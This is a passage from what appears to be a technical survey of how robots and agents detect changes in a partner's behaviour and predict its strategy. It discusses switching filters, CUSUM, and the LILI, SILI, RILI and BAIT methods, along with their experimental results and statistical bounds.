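*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) shows a similar problem in practice. Its agents build profiles of their partners' traits but have no mechanism for detecting change. The agents played 50 rounds against a scripted player whose traits switched after round 25. In the stag hunt, the profiles adapted so slowly that after the switch the agents chose the best move less reliably than agents without profiles. In the prisoner's dilemma, they still did better than agents without profiles, but worse than when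 the other player didn't change.

The problem is most severe when the agent has assigned a type a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by new evidence can't raise it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that most type-based methods for ad hoc teamwork assume that a teammate's type never changes. They also describe an alternative that turns the recent likelihoods of all the types into an image and trains a network to recognise switches from it, including switches to types with almost no probability.

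A simpler remedy is to mix a little of the initial belief back in after every update, which gives every type a minimum probability. With two types and an even initial belief, a 2% mixture is identical to the 1% switching filter. *RAPID* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2015) uses this method to track a teammate's goal. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* applies a similar rule, called Fixed Share, to clusters of partners.

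### The cost in false alarms

A filter that reacts after three contrary observations will also react when they occur by chance. A type A worker hands over from the right 20% of the time, so three in a row will happen after about 155 hand-overs on average. At one hand-over a minute, the robot would falsely detect a change about every two and a half hours.

The assumed chance of a switch controls this trade-off:

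| Assumed chance of a switch per step | Contrary actions in a row needed to favour type B | Average wait for such a run if the worker never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 3,900 steps |
| 1% | 3 | 155 steps |
| 10% | 2 | 30 steps |

Some mixed sequences also cause false alarms, so the true rates are somewhat higher. The robot could wait for more certainty before it acts. With a 1% switch chance, the probability of type B passes 95% after six contrary hand-overs in a row.

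The best setting for the detector depends on what the robot does after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the robot only offers the next part from the other side, but it could wipe out hours of learning if the robot deletes its model of the worker and starts again.

Sarratt and Jhala tested their filter in a maze game where two players had to catch a robber together. They compared it with an ordinary Bayesian filter in ten cases where the teammate changed targets. Their filter identified the new target significantly faster in six of these cases and was never significantly slower. In one maze, the average delay fell from 15.5 observations to 9.5. But their filter was less accurate overall in four of the 15 test cases. In one of these four, the teammate never changed targets, and their filter identified the right target in 34% of steps, compared with 40% for the ordinary filter. Sarratt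 and Jhala conclude that their method can be sensitive to noisy behaviour.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures the same trade-off for detectors that use only the team's score. Change-point detection tries to identify when the process generating a series of observations changes. In the experiment, a "speaker" agent sees the colour of a target and sends a message to a "listener", which has to move to the target. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers changed the colours of the landmarks, so the pair's communication convention might no longer work.

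All three detectors compared the distribution of recent values with that of slightly older ones. One used the raw scores and another averaged them over eight episodes. The third, called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), averaged the scores and then measured how much the average was changing. Each detector had three runs:

| Detector | Runs with a detection after the change | Average delay in episodes | Average false alarms before the change |
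|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 of 3 | 4,178 | 0.3 |
| Averaged scores | 3 of 3 | 52 | 300 |
| PPR | 3 of 3 | 262 | 8 |

The detector using averaged scores had the shortest delay, but it raised 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67. Alarms at random times would have caught the change about as quickly. PPR raised a false alarm only about once every 2,400 episodes, so its delay of 262 episodes is much better evidence that it responded to the change. However, PPR was very sensitive to its settings. One adjustment cut the delay to 142 episodes but raised the number of false alarms to 44, and another stopped it from detecting anything.

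### Tests with partners who switch

Robots that share a workspace need to detect changes much faster. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated two robot arms at a small table. One arm picked up and placed objects while the other followed one of four scripts: helping, competing for the object, blocking the way or barely moving. Once per episode, the second arm switched scripts without warning.

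The UA-ToM detector combines a running summary of the interaction with recent observations, the error in its latest prediction of the other arm's movement, and the similarity of the current behaviour to known types. Prediction error was the most important of these signals. In a single-run test, removing it lowered the detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed switches and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.12.

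UA-ToM detected 85.7% of switches within three timesteps, or 150 milliseconds, while a standard recurrent network detected 33.2%. The researchers report that every method detected all switches when allowed five timesteps, but also that the recurrent network took six or more in a quarter of cases, which seems inconsistent.

On average, the detectors reduced collisions after a switch by 52%, from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode. A second test, with longer episodes and more runs, didn't repeat this benefit. Without a detector, the robot had 2.4 collisions after the switch and spent 5.0 steps dangerously close to the other arm, compared with 2.6 collisions and 4.8 steps with UA-ToM. With another method, the robot detected 97.3% of switches but spent 13.4 steps too close, so detecting a switch helps only if the robot then responds well. Naik and colleagues note that they tested only scripted partners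 with distinct types, not people.

Some methods respond to a switch without explicitly flagging it. In *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained agents for teams whose other members could change partway through an episode. Their method, Fastap, generates a variety of teammates, sorts them into clusters, and then trains a network to summarise recent history as a short list of numbers called the context. Training rewards contexts that settle quickly for one cluster and differ clearly between clusters. The context should therefore change when the teammates do, and the agent's policy takes it as an input.

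Fastap doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. It uses the Chinese restaurant process, in which larger clusters are more likely to gain new members but there is always some chance of starting a new cluster. Suppose nine groups of teammates are already divided into clusters of six and three. With a typical setting, a tenth group has a prior probability of 60% of joining the larger cluster, 30% of joining the smaller one, and 10% of starting its own. Fastap then weights these probabilities by how well each cluster predicts the new group's actions.

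Zhang and colleagues tested this in a game where agents cooperate to collect food. With teammates who never changed, Fastap scored 0.642 and the best alternative 0.637. When teammates changed every five to eight steps, the scores were 0.562 and 0.415. Without the clustering, Fastap scored only 0.400. Its advantage was less clear at other rates of change. When teammates changed every two to nine steps, another method scored 0.514 and Fastap 0.484, but both scores varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

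After detecting a change, an agent has to decide how much to forget. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), the agent watches for a change in its rewards, then clears its whole interaction history and starts exploring again. Clearing everything suits a new partner better than a familiar one. In a version of Overcooked with hidden information, the agent succeeded 43.5% of the time when its partners changed halfway through ten episodes, compared with 55.3% when they stayed the same. Sequence models such as *CooT* can adapt without a separate detector.

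### Why gradual drift is hard to detect

All these tests used sudden switches. Suppose instead that a worker starts out averaging 60 seconds per part, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and gets 0.02 seconds faster with each part. After 500 parts, the worker is 10 seconds faster, and a robot that kept its old timing would be late with every delivery. But if the robot's detector compares the average of the last 20 parts with that of the 20 before, the expected difference is only 0.4 seconds. Chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 0.95 seconds, so the detector will rarely flag a change, however far the worker drifts.

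PPR has a similar weakness because it squares each change in the average score. If the score suddenly drops by 50 points, its eight-episode average falls by 6.25 per episode, which becomes about 39 after squaring. If the score instead drops by 1 point per episode for 50 episodes, the squared change is 1, which ordinary noise can easily hide.

A more sensitive detector can instead add too many models. Suppose RL-CD starts a new model whenever the worker's average is more than 3 seconds from that of every existing model. As the average falls from 60 to 45 seconds, RL-CD will add new models at about 57, 54, 51 and 48 seconds. Each one starts with no data, even though the worker has barely changed since the last part.

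The two-type filter also performs poorly when a worker's habits move gradually from type A to type B. At some point the worker will hand over from each side half of the time. The filter will then keep switching between the two types, although neither describes the worker well and the worker's habits are hardly changing.

One solution is to add up small differences over time. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this with

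$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

In the example, $x_t$ is how many seconds faster part $t$ was than the original average, and $k$ is an allowance for small differences. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 1.5 seconds and the threshold is 15. Ignoring random variation, $S_t$ starts to grow after 75 parts and triggers an alarm at about part 114, when the worker is only 2.3 seconds faster. If the worker never changed, random variation would cause a false alarm about once every 940 parts.

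The $\max$ has a similar effect to the 1% switch chance in the filter. It stops a long period of normal behaviour from building up a negative total that later evidence would have to overcome. However, a CUSUM test needs a reasonable model of normal behaviour, which is harder to specify for a cook's movements than for the time per part.

Sliding windows can also work if the robot compares recent data with a much older reference. After 200 parts, the average of the last 20 is 3.6 seconds below that of the first 20, almost four times the standard deviation expected from chance. The robot can also skip detection and estimate the worker's speed from the latest window alone. Its estimate will lag behind a steady drift, like that of the tag-playing robot that averaged recent hiding places.

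Other methods limit the number of contexts. *Reinforcement Learning In Presence Of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* uses a "sticky" prior, which favours staying in the current context, and a procedure that removes spurious contexts. This could stop the number of contexts from growing indefinitely, but when contexts are merged, one policy must cover a wider range of behaviour.

The robot could also adjust its existing policy instead of switching to another. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes the other agent's behaviour with a parameter $\kappa$ and calculates how the best policy parameters $\theta^*$ change with it. After a small change $\Delta\kappa$, the corrected policy is approximately

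$$\theta^*(\kappa+\Delta\kappa)\approx\theta^*(\kappa)+\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\kappa}\,\Delta\kappa.$$

For example, let $\kappa$ be the worker's average time per part and $\theta$ the time the robot waits before bringing the next one. If the best wait falls by 0.8 seconds for every second the worker saves per part, then it falls by 1.6 seconds when the worker becomes 2 seconds faster. The robot can start further learning from this shorter wait and doesn't need a new context. The method assumes that the agent already knows the new value of $\kappa$ or can identify it. A robot can measure a worker's speed with a clock, but it has to infer a partner's strategy from the interaction.

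## How can an agent learn a partner's hidden strategy and predict its changes?

In the game of tag, the robot never sees where its partner hides, but its reward at each step is the negative of its distance from the partner. Its record of the round therefore contains information about the hiding place. One distance usually narrows the hiding place to two points on the circle, and a second distance, measured from somewhere else, usually shows which is right. A neural network can learn to extract this information without ever being told where the partner hid. It can then learn how the hiding place changes from one round to the next.

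### LILI: from the last interaction to the next strategy

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), a method for learning a partner's hidden strategy and predicting how it will change. LILI's main parts are an encoder, a decoder and a policy.

The encoder takes the robot's record of the last interaction, $\tau^{i-1}$ (its states, actions and rewards), and outputs a prediction of the partner's strategy in the next one, $z^i$, as a list of eight numbers. The robot never learns the true strategy, so there is no correct answer to train the encoder on directly. Instead, the decoder takes $z^i$, along with the robot's state and action at some step of interaction $i$, and predicts the next state and the reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

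$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p\bigl(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid z^{i},s_t,a_t\bigr),\qquad z^{i}=\mathcal{E}(\tau^{i-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $p$ is the probability that the decoder gives to what actually happened at step $t$ of interaction $i$. The decoder doesn't receive $\tau^{i-1}$ itself, so everything it uses about this partner's last move has to come through $z^i$. In the tag game, it can't predict the rewards well unless $z^i$ contains the hiding place in some form.

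The encoder approximates the latent dynamics, which also depend on the partner's previous strategy. Xie and colleagues don't give the encoder that strategy as a separate input because the record of the last interaction usually reveals it.

The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z^i)$ chooses the robot's actions based on its state and the predicted strategy. It learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic algorithm, to maximise

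$$\sum_{i}\gamma^{i}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}R(s_t,z^{i})\Bigr].$$

The robot's objective adds up reward across interactions, so the robot can gain by accepting less reward now if that moves the partner to a better strategy later. LOLA also tries to influence the other agent's strategy, by calculating that agent's next learning step. LILI instead learns from experience how its behaviour affects the partner, without needing the partner's parameters or reward function.

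Xie and colleagues tested LILI in a simulated game of tag. The target hides on a circle, and it moves about 11 degrees clockwise if the robot finishes a round inside the circle and the same amount anticlockwise if the robot finishes outside. The robot starts off-centre, so some hiding places are closer to it than others. When they trained LILI to maximise each round's reward separately, the robot learned to go straight to the target wherever it was. The full version, which maximises reward across rounds, learned to stop short in some rounds and overshoot in others, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. SAC on its own, with no model of the partner, learned to go to the centre of the circle, which is a moderate distance from every hiding place.

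Xie and colleagues then used LILI in the air-hockey experiment mentioned earlier, in which the striker aims away from where the other robot last blocked. A robot that moved at random blocked 18% of shots. SAC blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, and LILI blocked 91%. The robot also earned a bonus for blocking on the left, which gave it an incentive to draw shots there. LILI got the striker to aim left 41% of the time, compared with about a third for the version that ignored future rounds. No robot could have drawn more than 50% of shots to the left, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

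The results with a person are much more limited. One expert player, who followed the same rule as the robot striker, took 40 shots against each of two trained robots. SAC blocked 18 of them, and the version of LILI that ignored future rounds blocked 29. The full version was too brittle to use because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when the person's shots were slightly off. As Stanford AI Lab points out, the person's imperfect aim added noise that was absent from the robot's training. The test therefore supports LILI's ability to predict a person who follows a familiar rule, but not its ability to influence one.

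In simulation, LILI tolerated noise better than this result might suggest. In the tag task, its average reward was −0.72 when the target's steps were exact and about −1.7 when the random variation in each step was as large as the step itself. SAC scored about −5.0. LILI did worse when the target had a longer memory and moved according to where the robot had finished in most of the last 11 rounds. Its reward fell to −4.5, close to SAC's −5.2, even though LILI's encoder received all 11 rounds. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on shorter histories.

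### SILI: making the partner easier to predict

A robot can also reduce how much it must predict. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two volleyball players and a ball that lands between them. One player can step back every time, so that the other learns to take the ball. This is simpler than trying to learn exactly when the other will go for it.

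Their method, Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), adds a reward for this to LILI:

$$R_{\text{total}}=(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}}-\beta\,d(z^{i},z^{i-1}).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two successive predictions of the partner's strategy, and the weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of stability. The policy takes both predictions as inputs.

For example, suppose a robot can earn 1 per round by following a partner who changes strategy every time, or 0.8 by keeping the partner on a single strategy. If every change counts as a distance of 1, following scores $1-2\beta$ and stability scores $0.8(1-\beta)$, so the robot prefers stability when $\beta$ is above 1/6. At $\beta=0.5$, it would prefer any stable strategy that earned more than 0 per round, even though following earns 1. A high $\beta$ makes the task easier to learn but can lead the robot to accept a low reward.

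The extra reward helped most in a communication task. A speaker tells a listener in code which landmark to go to, and switches to a random new code unless the listener passes close by. This detour lowers the listener's reward at first, because it still has to learn what the code means. SILI learned to take the detour after about 250 interactions and then learned the code. LILI found the detour after about 1,250 interactions but abandoned it because its task reward had dropped. SILI even did better than an agent that could observe the speaker's current code but had to learn what each new code meant.

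Wang and colleagues tested SILI only with artificial partners, and they note that stabilising a partner is not always possible. For example, SILI could not stabilise the independent person in the tower task, who cycles through the blocks whatever the robot does. Where stabilising is possible, it does not reduce long-run task performance as long as the stable strategy is at least as good for the robot as any other.

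### What fails when partners follow different rules

LILI and SILI learn one mapping from the last interaction to the next strategy and apply it to every partner. Suppose one hider moves forward 30 degrees after every round and another moves back 30. If both hide at 100 degrees and the robot behaves the same way with each, it records identical interactions, so the encoder must make the same prediction for both. If the two hiders are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 100 degrees, but the hiders will be at 130 and 70.

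A few more rounds would remove the ambiguity. A hider who was at 10, 40, 70 and then 100 degrees will probably go to 130, and one who was at 190, 160, 130 and then 100 will probably go to 70.

The first version of Robustly Influencing Latent Intent (RILI), by Parekh and colleagues, made this change by using a recurrent encoder that took the last four interactions instead of one. In three simulated tasks with partners who switched among three rules, it coordinated better on average than LILI and SILI. The later version, by Parekh and Losey, also represents the partner's rule separately from the partner's strategy.

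### How RILI works

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy encoder $\mathcal{E}_z$ | The last interaction, $\tau^i$ | The strategy the partner used in it, $z^i$ |
| Dynamics encoder $\mathcal{E}_p$ | The last four strategies | A description of the partner's rule, $p$ |
| Predictor $\phi$ | $p$, $z^i$ and $\tau^i$ | The partner's next strategy, $z^{i+1}$ |
| Decoder $\mathcal{D}$ | A strategy, and the robot's states and actions | The robot's rewards |
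| Policy $\pi$ | The robot's state, the predicted strategy, $p$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ | An action |

In the tag game, the strategy encoder could infer from the rewards that the hider was at 100 degrees. The dynamics encoder could take the hider's last four positions, 10, 40, 70 and 100, and produce a $p$ that represents "moves forward by 30 degrees". The predictor would combine the two and output a $z^{i+1}$ that represents 130. In practice, $z$ and $p$ are lists of ten numbers each, and they need not correspond to an angle or any other simple quantity.

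Two losses train these networks. Writing $r^i$ for the rewards in interaction $i$ and $\xi^i$ for the robot's states and actions, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_z=\bigl\lVert r^{i}-\mathcal{D}(\xi^{i},\mathcal{E}_z(\tau^{i}))\bigr\rVert,\qquad
\mathcal{L}_\phi=\bigl\lVert r^{i+1}-\mathcal{D}(\xi^{i+1},\phi(p,z^{i},\tau^{i}))\bigr\rVert.$$

The first is small when the decoder can use $z^i$ to reconstruct the rewards of the interaction that just ended, and the second when it can use the predicted $z^{i+1}$ to reconstruct the rewards of the next one. Because both use the same decoder, the predictor must represent future strategies in the same code that the strategy encoder uses for past ones. Unlike LILI's decoder, this one reconstructs only rewards, not changes in the robot's state.

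The dynamics encoder and the predictor each output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single value. The full loss includes a third term for these:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_z+\mathcal{L}_\phi+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises means far from 0 and standard deviations far from 1. A very confident prediction therefore adds to the loss, so training favours such a prediction only if it improves the reward predictions enough to offset the added loss.

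The policy takes $\sigma$ as an input because the best action can depend on how reliable the prediction is. Suppose there are five blocks in a row, and the robot loses 1 point for each place between its choice and the person's. If the person is equally likely to take any block, the robot loses an average of 1.2 points by choosing the middle block and 2 by choosing an end block. The robot should reach for an end block only if it thinks the person is more than 50% likely to take that block. If the probability is lower, choosing the block next to it gives a lower average loss.

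The policy also needs $p$, because two people with the same next strategy may react differently afterwards. In the tower task, the robot earns a bonus when the person takes the block on their right, which is the easiest for the robot to reach. Suppose two people are both about to take the left block, but one is cycling through the blocks and the other copies the robot's last choice. With the first person, the robot should match their choice. With the second, the robot may do better to take the right block and miss one match, because the person will then choose that block next time.

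The dynamics encoder receives the partner's past strategies but not what the robot did in between, which may be a weakness. A person who moved because of the robot and one who would have moved anyway can produce the same sequence of hiding places. Parekh and Losey reason that $z$ already summarises the whole interaction, so it may contain some information about the robot's behaviour, and they report that the simplification works well in their experiments.

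### Simulated partners with changing rules

Parekh and Losey compared RILI with LILI, SILI, SAC and an "oracle", a robot that is always given the partner's current strategy, in simulated versions of tag, driving and reaching for objects. In each task, the partner followed one of four or five rules, some of which did not depend on the robot's behavior, and had a 1% chance of switching to another rule after each interaction. In all three tasks, RILI's reward approached the oracle's, while LILI's and SILI's stayed closer to SAC's.

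The gap was wider in the version of tag with about 300 rules over 30,000 rounds. RILI again came close to the oracle, but LILI and SILI did no better than SAC, which goes to the centre every time. The test described earlier, in which the first five hiders returned, came after this kind of training.

To find less familiar rules, Parekh and Losey asked people online how they would evade the robot and grouped the answers into four rules. In one, the hider goes to the point opposite the robot's last position, and in another, it goes to a random point in the opposite quarter of the circle. All four depend on what the robot did, whereas every hider in RILI's training had moved by a fixed step regardless. RILI's reward dropped when these new hiders appeared but returned to near the oracle's level over 1,000 rounds of further learning, which is still a long time for a person to wait. LILI and SILI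 recovered only to the level of SAC.

Every method did worse when the partner's rule changed more often. RILI stayed close to the oracle when the chance of a change was 5% per round, but fell behind at 20%. Its design explains why, since the dynamics encoder needs the last four strategies to follow the same rule as the next one. A single rule covers all five strategies about 97% of the time when the chance of a change is 1%, but only about half the time when it is 20%.

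More complicated strategies were also difficult. In a version of the reaching task, the partner picked three of eight objects in a particular order, and the robot had to reach for them in the same order. RILI earned more reward than competing methods but had not matched the oracle after 50,000 interactions.

### Three experiments with people

Parekh and colleagues ran the first user study in 2022 with a different tower task. The robot arm pushed four coloured blocks towards a person, some closer than others, and the person stacked them. The robot's goal was a particular tower, but it could influence the stacking order only by where it left the blocks. It had already trained with four simulated rules, such as putting the closest block at the bottom.

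The study used a variant called RILI-Transfer, which keeps the trained policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder with the new person. The robot then picks the sequence of actions from its past experience that the decoder predicts will earn the most reward. It can already push blocks, so it has to learn only how this person responds. In simulation, RILI-Transfer adapted to a new partner faster than retraining everything did.

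Eighteen people each built 35 towers with a robot running either RILI-Transfer or SILI. Parekh and colleagues assigned each person one of three building rules, one of which the robot had never trained with. RILI-Transfer earned significantly more reward than SILI over the last five towers. SILI often left all the blocks at about the same distance, so people had no reason to take them in the order that the robot was rewarded for. The study shows that the robot can adapt to an unfamiliar rule within 35 interactions, but the rules were instructions from the experimenters rather than habits that people had developed.

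The tag experiment with 22 people, described earlier, allowed more natural behaviour, apart from the limit on each move. LILI and RILI both started without training, and RILI caught people 37% more often. A catch meant finishing within half a radius of the person. This definition penalises a robot that waits in the centre when it is unsure, because it can never catch anyone from there. But RILI also finished closer to people throughout the experiment, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the definition.

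Parekh and Losey also measured whether RILI influenced where people hid. The robot started each round halfway between the centre and the top of the circle, so it could reach people in the upper half more easily. People hiding at random would be there about half of the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. This is the most direct evidence that RILI can influence real people, but those rounds came from only about two people, because each person played about 680 rounds per algorithm.

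The tower-matching experiment tested how quickly a trained robot could adapt. LILI and RILI trained for 10,000 interactions with the independent, competitive and collaborative simulated people. They then worked with 11 real people for 30 interactions each, without seeing which of five blocks the person took.

LILI took the middle block 86.7% of the time, although people working with it chose that block in only 33.6% of interactions. As in the five-block example above, taking the middle block is what a robot should do if it can't tell which block the person will choose. RILI took the middle block 24% of the time, close to the 22% for the people working with it, and it matched people's choices significantly more often than LILI did. LILI did best with two participants who copied the robot's last choice. It kept taking the middle block, so they started taking it too. A robot can therefore coordinate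 with a cooperative partner without predicting anything, so partners who ignore or oppose the robot are a better test of prediction.

The reported significance levels for the tag and tower-matching experiments probably overstate the evidence. Both experiments used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and the $Z$ values (12.8 and 3.9 in magnitude) are larger than the test can produce with 22 and 11 pairs of scores, respectively. The tests must therefore have counted individual interactions, which are not independent when the same person produces many of them. A simpler comparison still favours RILI in the tower experiment, where it matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 people. If the two algorithms were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 1% of the time.

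### A bound on performance with new partners

Parekh and Losey use a PAC-Bayes bound to address how well a robot tested with a few people will do with others. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and such bounds limit how much worse a learned system's average performance can be on new cases than on the cases already seen.

Let the cost of an interaction be the robot's negative reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the robot's average cost with $N$ partners is $C_S$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected cost $C_P$ across the whole population of partners satisfies

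$$C_P\le C_S+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)+\ln\bigl(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\bigr)}{2N}}.$$

RILI starts with a standard normal distribution $P_0$ for $z$ and $p$, and infers the distribution $P$ after observing a partner. The divergence is 0 if the observations don't change these distributions, and grows as the robot's inferences become more specific.

The square root is the slack, or the most that the cost could rise with new partners at the chosen level of confidence. With a divergence of 2 and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the slack for 10 partners is

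$$\sqrt{\frac{2+\ln(2\sqrt{10}/0.05)}{20}}\approx0.58.$$

For 40 partners, the slack is about 0.31. If the measured cost is 0.2, the bound on the expected cost falls from 0.78 to 0.51. Reducing the slack to 0.1 would take about 440 partners. Only the number of partners affects the slack, so 10 people who each play 1,000 rounds give the same slack as 10 people who each play 100.

Parekh and Losey checked the bound in the simulated tag game. They trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 hiders, froze its weights, and measured its cost with 1,000 new hiders from the same distribution. The cost stayed below the bound in each case, and both fell as the number of training hiders rose.

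The bound assumes that the robot stops learning and that new partners come from the same population as the old ones, and neither assumption fits a factory robot very well. A robot tested with students may later work with experienced machinists, and a robot that keeps learning no longer has the weights the bound applies to. The robot's behaviour could also change how its partners respond, so even the workers it was tested with could come to behave like a different population.

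The derivation also wrongly treats the cost of acting on a given $z$ and $p$ as fixed in advance. This cost depends on the policy, which learned from the same $N$ partners. The divergence covers only $z$ and $p$, not the networks' weights, so a policy overfitted to its training partners could have a low measured cost and a small divergence but still do badly with new partners.

The designer could avoid this by training the robot first and then measuring its cost with $N$ new people. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler result, then gives a slack of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, which is about 0.39 for 10 people and 0.19 for 40. This is tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound and needs no divergence, but it still assumes that the population is stable and the robot has stopped learning.

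### Newer methods

RILI holds its prediction of $z$ constant throughout an interaction. If a hider could move halfway through a round, the robot would still head for the place it predicted at the start. The robot's rewards would indicate that the prediction was wrong, but the encoders would use them only after the round ended.

Several newer methods revise their estimate during the task. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that guides a pedestrian whose destination it doesn't know. The robot tries to lead the pedestrian to street corners where their choice will rule out most of the remaining destinations, while staying on a good route to the most likely one. If it infers that the pedestrian has changed destination, it updates its belief and adjusts its help. Unlike RILI, this method requires the robot to see the pedestrian's actions.

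*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) introduced TALENTS, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* develops the same approach. TALENTS learns a space of strategies from recordings of play, groups the strategies into clusters, and trains an agent to cooperate with each cluster. During play, the agent keeps updating its estimate of which cluster fits its current partner. In an online study with unfamiliar people, it outperformed existing agents. It adjusts to a change in strategy after the change appears in the partner's play, whereas RILI tries to predict the partner's next strategy before the interaction starts.

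Another agent, IAD, adjusts its low-level actions to the partner's skill and style of coordination. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports joint rewards 22% to 47% higher when people played Overcooked with IAD than with HiPT, an earlier method. This is good evidence that IAD adapts to new partners, but it doesn't show how well the agent would follow one person's changes over many sessions.

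RILI also leaves out how the robot's own behaviour can change a partner's rule. Sagheb and colleagues include this effect in their equations and argue that LILI and similar methods are simplified cases of their more general problem. They tested robots based on these equations with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove alongside a simulated car. Over more than 25 interactions, these robots maintained their influence on people better than robots using earlier methods.

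Solving the general problem exactly takes a lot of computation. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster approximation for a robot car that repeatedly merges in front of a human driver. The method tracks two hidden variables. The driver's strategy $z$ is the current balance between making progress and avoiding a collision, and it can change at every timestep. The driver's belief $\phi$ about whether the robot will give way changes more slowly and carries over from one encounter to the next. A driver who expects the robot to give way tends to put more weight on progress.

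BAIT estimates both the belief and the strategy with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. The filter has 20 guesses about the belief, each with its own 50 guesses about the strategy. The driver's actions provide evidence about both, and the gap between the cars and how fast it closes provide extra evidence about the belief. The whole controller takes about 0.11 seconds per step, fast enough to run on a real vehicle.

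In a study, 30 people each drove through 20 merges with each of three versions of BAIT. One version behaved predictably, one behaved unpredictably to keep its influence, and one switched between the two. The switching version held drivers back about as much as the unpredictable one did. Drivers gave it a median trust rating of 3 out of 7, compared with 2 for the unpredictable version and 5 for the predictable one.

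The filter's estimates of these drivers' beliefs had low errors, but nobody could observe the true beliefs. Mun and colleagues instead calculated reference values from the recorded driving, using the filter's assumptions about how belief, strategy and action are related. The low errors therefore show that the filter's estimates are close to those from a more thorough calculation under the same model, but they don't show that the model describes what drivers believed. BAIT's designers also had to specify in advance what the driver cares about and how beliefs affect driving. RILI learns its own description of the partner from the robot's rewards, but needs thousands of practice interactions.

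## Is a continuous strategy space better than a finite set of strategies?

RILI represents its partner's strategy as ten continuous numbers, so it doesn't need to match the partner to a known type. Bayesian policy reuse and most context-detection methods instead choose from a list of types or modes. RILI's approach seems better suited to human drift, since a person who changes gradually will spend time between the listed types. But a list can be easier to search and to train for, and much of the theory about changing partners assumes a finite list.

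A designer can choose between a finite set and a continuous space in at least three places, and evidence about one choice doesn't settle the others. The partners an agent trains with can come from a finite pool or a continuous space. During play, the agent can describe its current partner with a label or a list of numbers. It can choose among a few separate responses or use one policy that varies smoothly with the description.

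### The case for a continuous space

Suppose the tag-playing robot has four prototype hiding places, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and assumes every hider is at the nearest one. Its largest error is 45 degrees, for a hider midway between two prototypes, and its average error is 22.5 degrees if hiders are spread evenly around the circle. With 12 evenly spaced prototypes, the largest error falls to 15 degrees and the average to 7.5. A robot that represents the angle itself has no rounding error, but it still has to estimate the angle.

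A list of only twelve prototypes is practical here because a hiding place is a single number. A grid with ten cells per axis needs 100 cells in two dimensions and $10^{10}$ in ten, the number of dimensions in RILI's $z$. Practising for one second in each of those ten-dimensional cells would take a robot about 317 years. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that covering every strategy with its own training partner quickly becomes impractical in complex tasks. But prototypes don't have to form a grid. If real partners occupy only a few regions of the space, a designer can place prototypes only there.

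A finite set of strategies also makes gradual drift look like sudden jumps. If a hider moves 5 degrees every round, the nearest of the 12 prototypes changes every six rounds, so the robot sees a stationary hider who occasionally jumps 30 degrees. If the robot treats the prototypes as labels with no information about which ones are neighbours, it can't tell that the next jump will probably be to the neighbouring one. The same problem made the two-type filter flip back and forth earlier.

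A continuous space also lets the robot apply what it learns about one strategy to similar ones. If it learns a separate response to each of the 12 prototypes, 120 rounds of practice give each response only ten. A single network that takes the angle as input can use rounds at 90 and 110 degrees to improve its behaviour at 100. *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) criticises libraries of opponent models for using too much memory and time. Its method learns a space of policies instead, so that an agent can adapt to an unseen opponent without updating its weights.

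This sharing helps only if similar strategies call for similar responses. In one Overcooked kitchen, the cooks walk round a ring, and an agent has to match its partner's direction. There is no useful response halfway between clockwise and anticlockwise. Liang and colleagues built a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, and two players following different recipes can ruin the dish. A smooth policy that blends its responses to the two kinds of partner could do worse than either response alone.

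### When a short list is enough

Many strategies can have the same best response. In the three-block tower task, a person who ignores the robot could have any of infinitely many sets of probabilities for red, orange and blue, but the robot needs only three responses, one for each block. The influence function described earlier groups beliefs in the same way.

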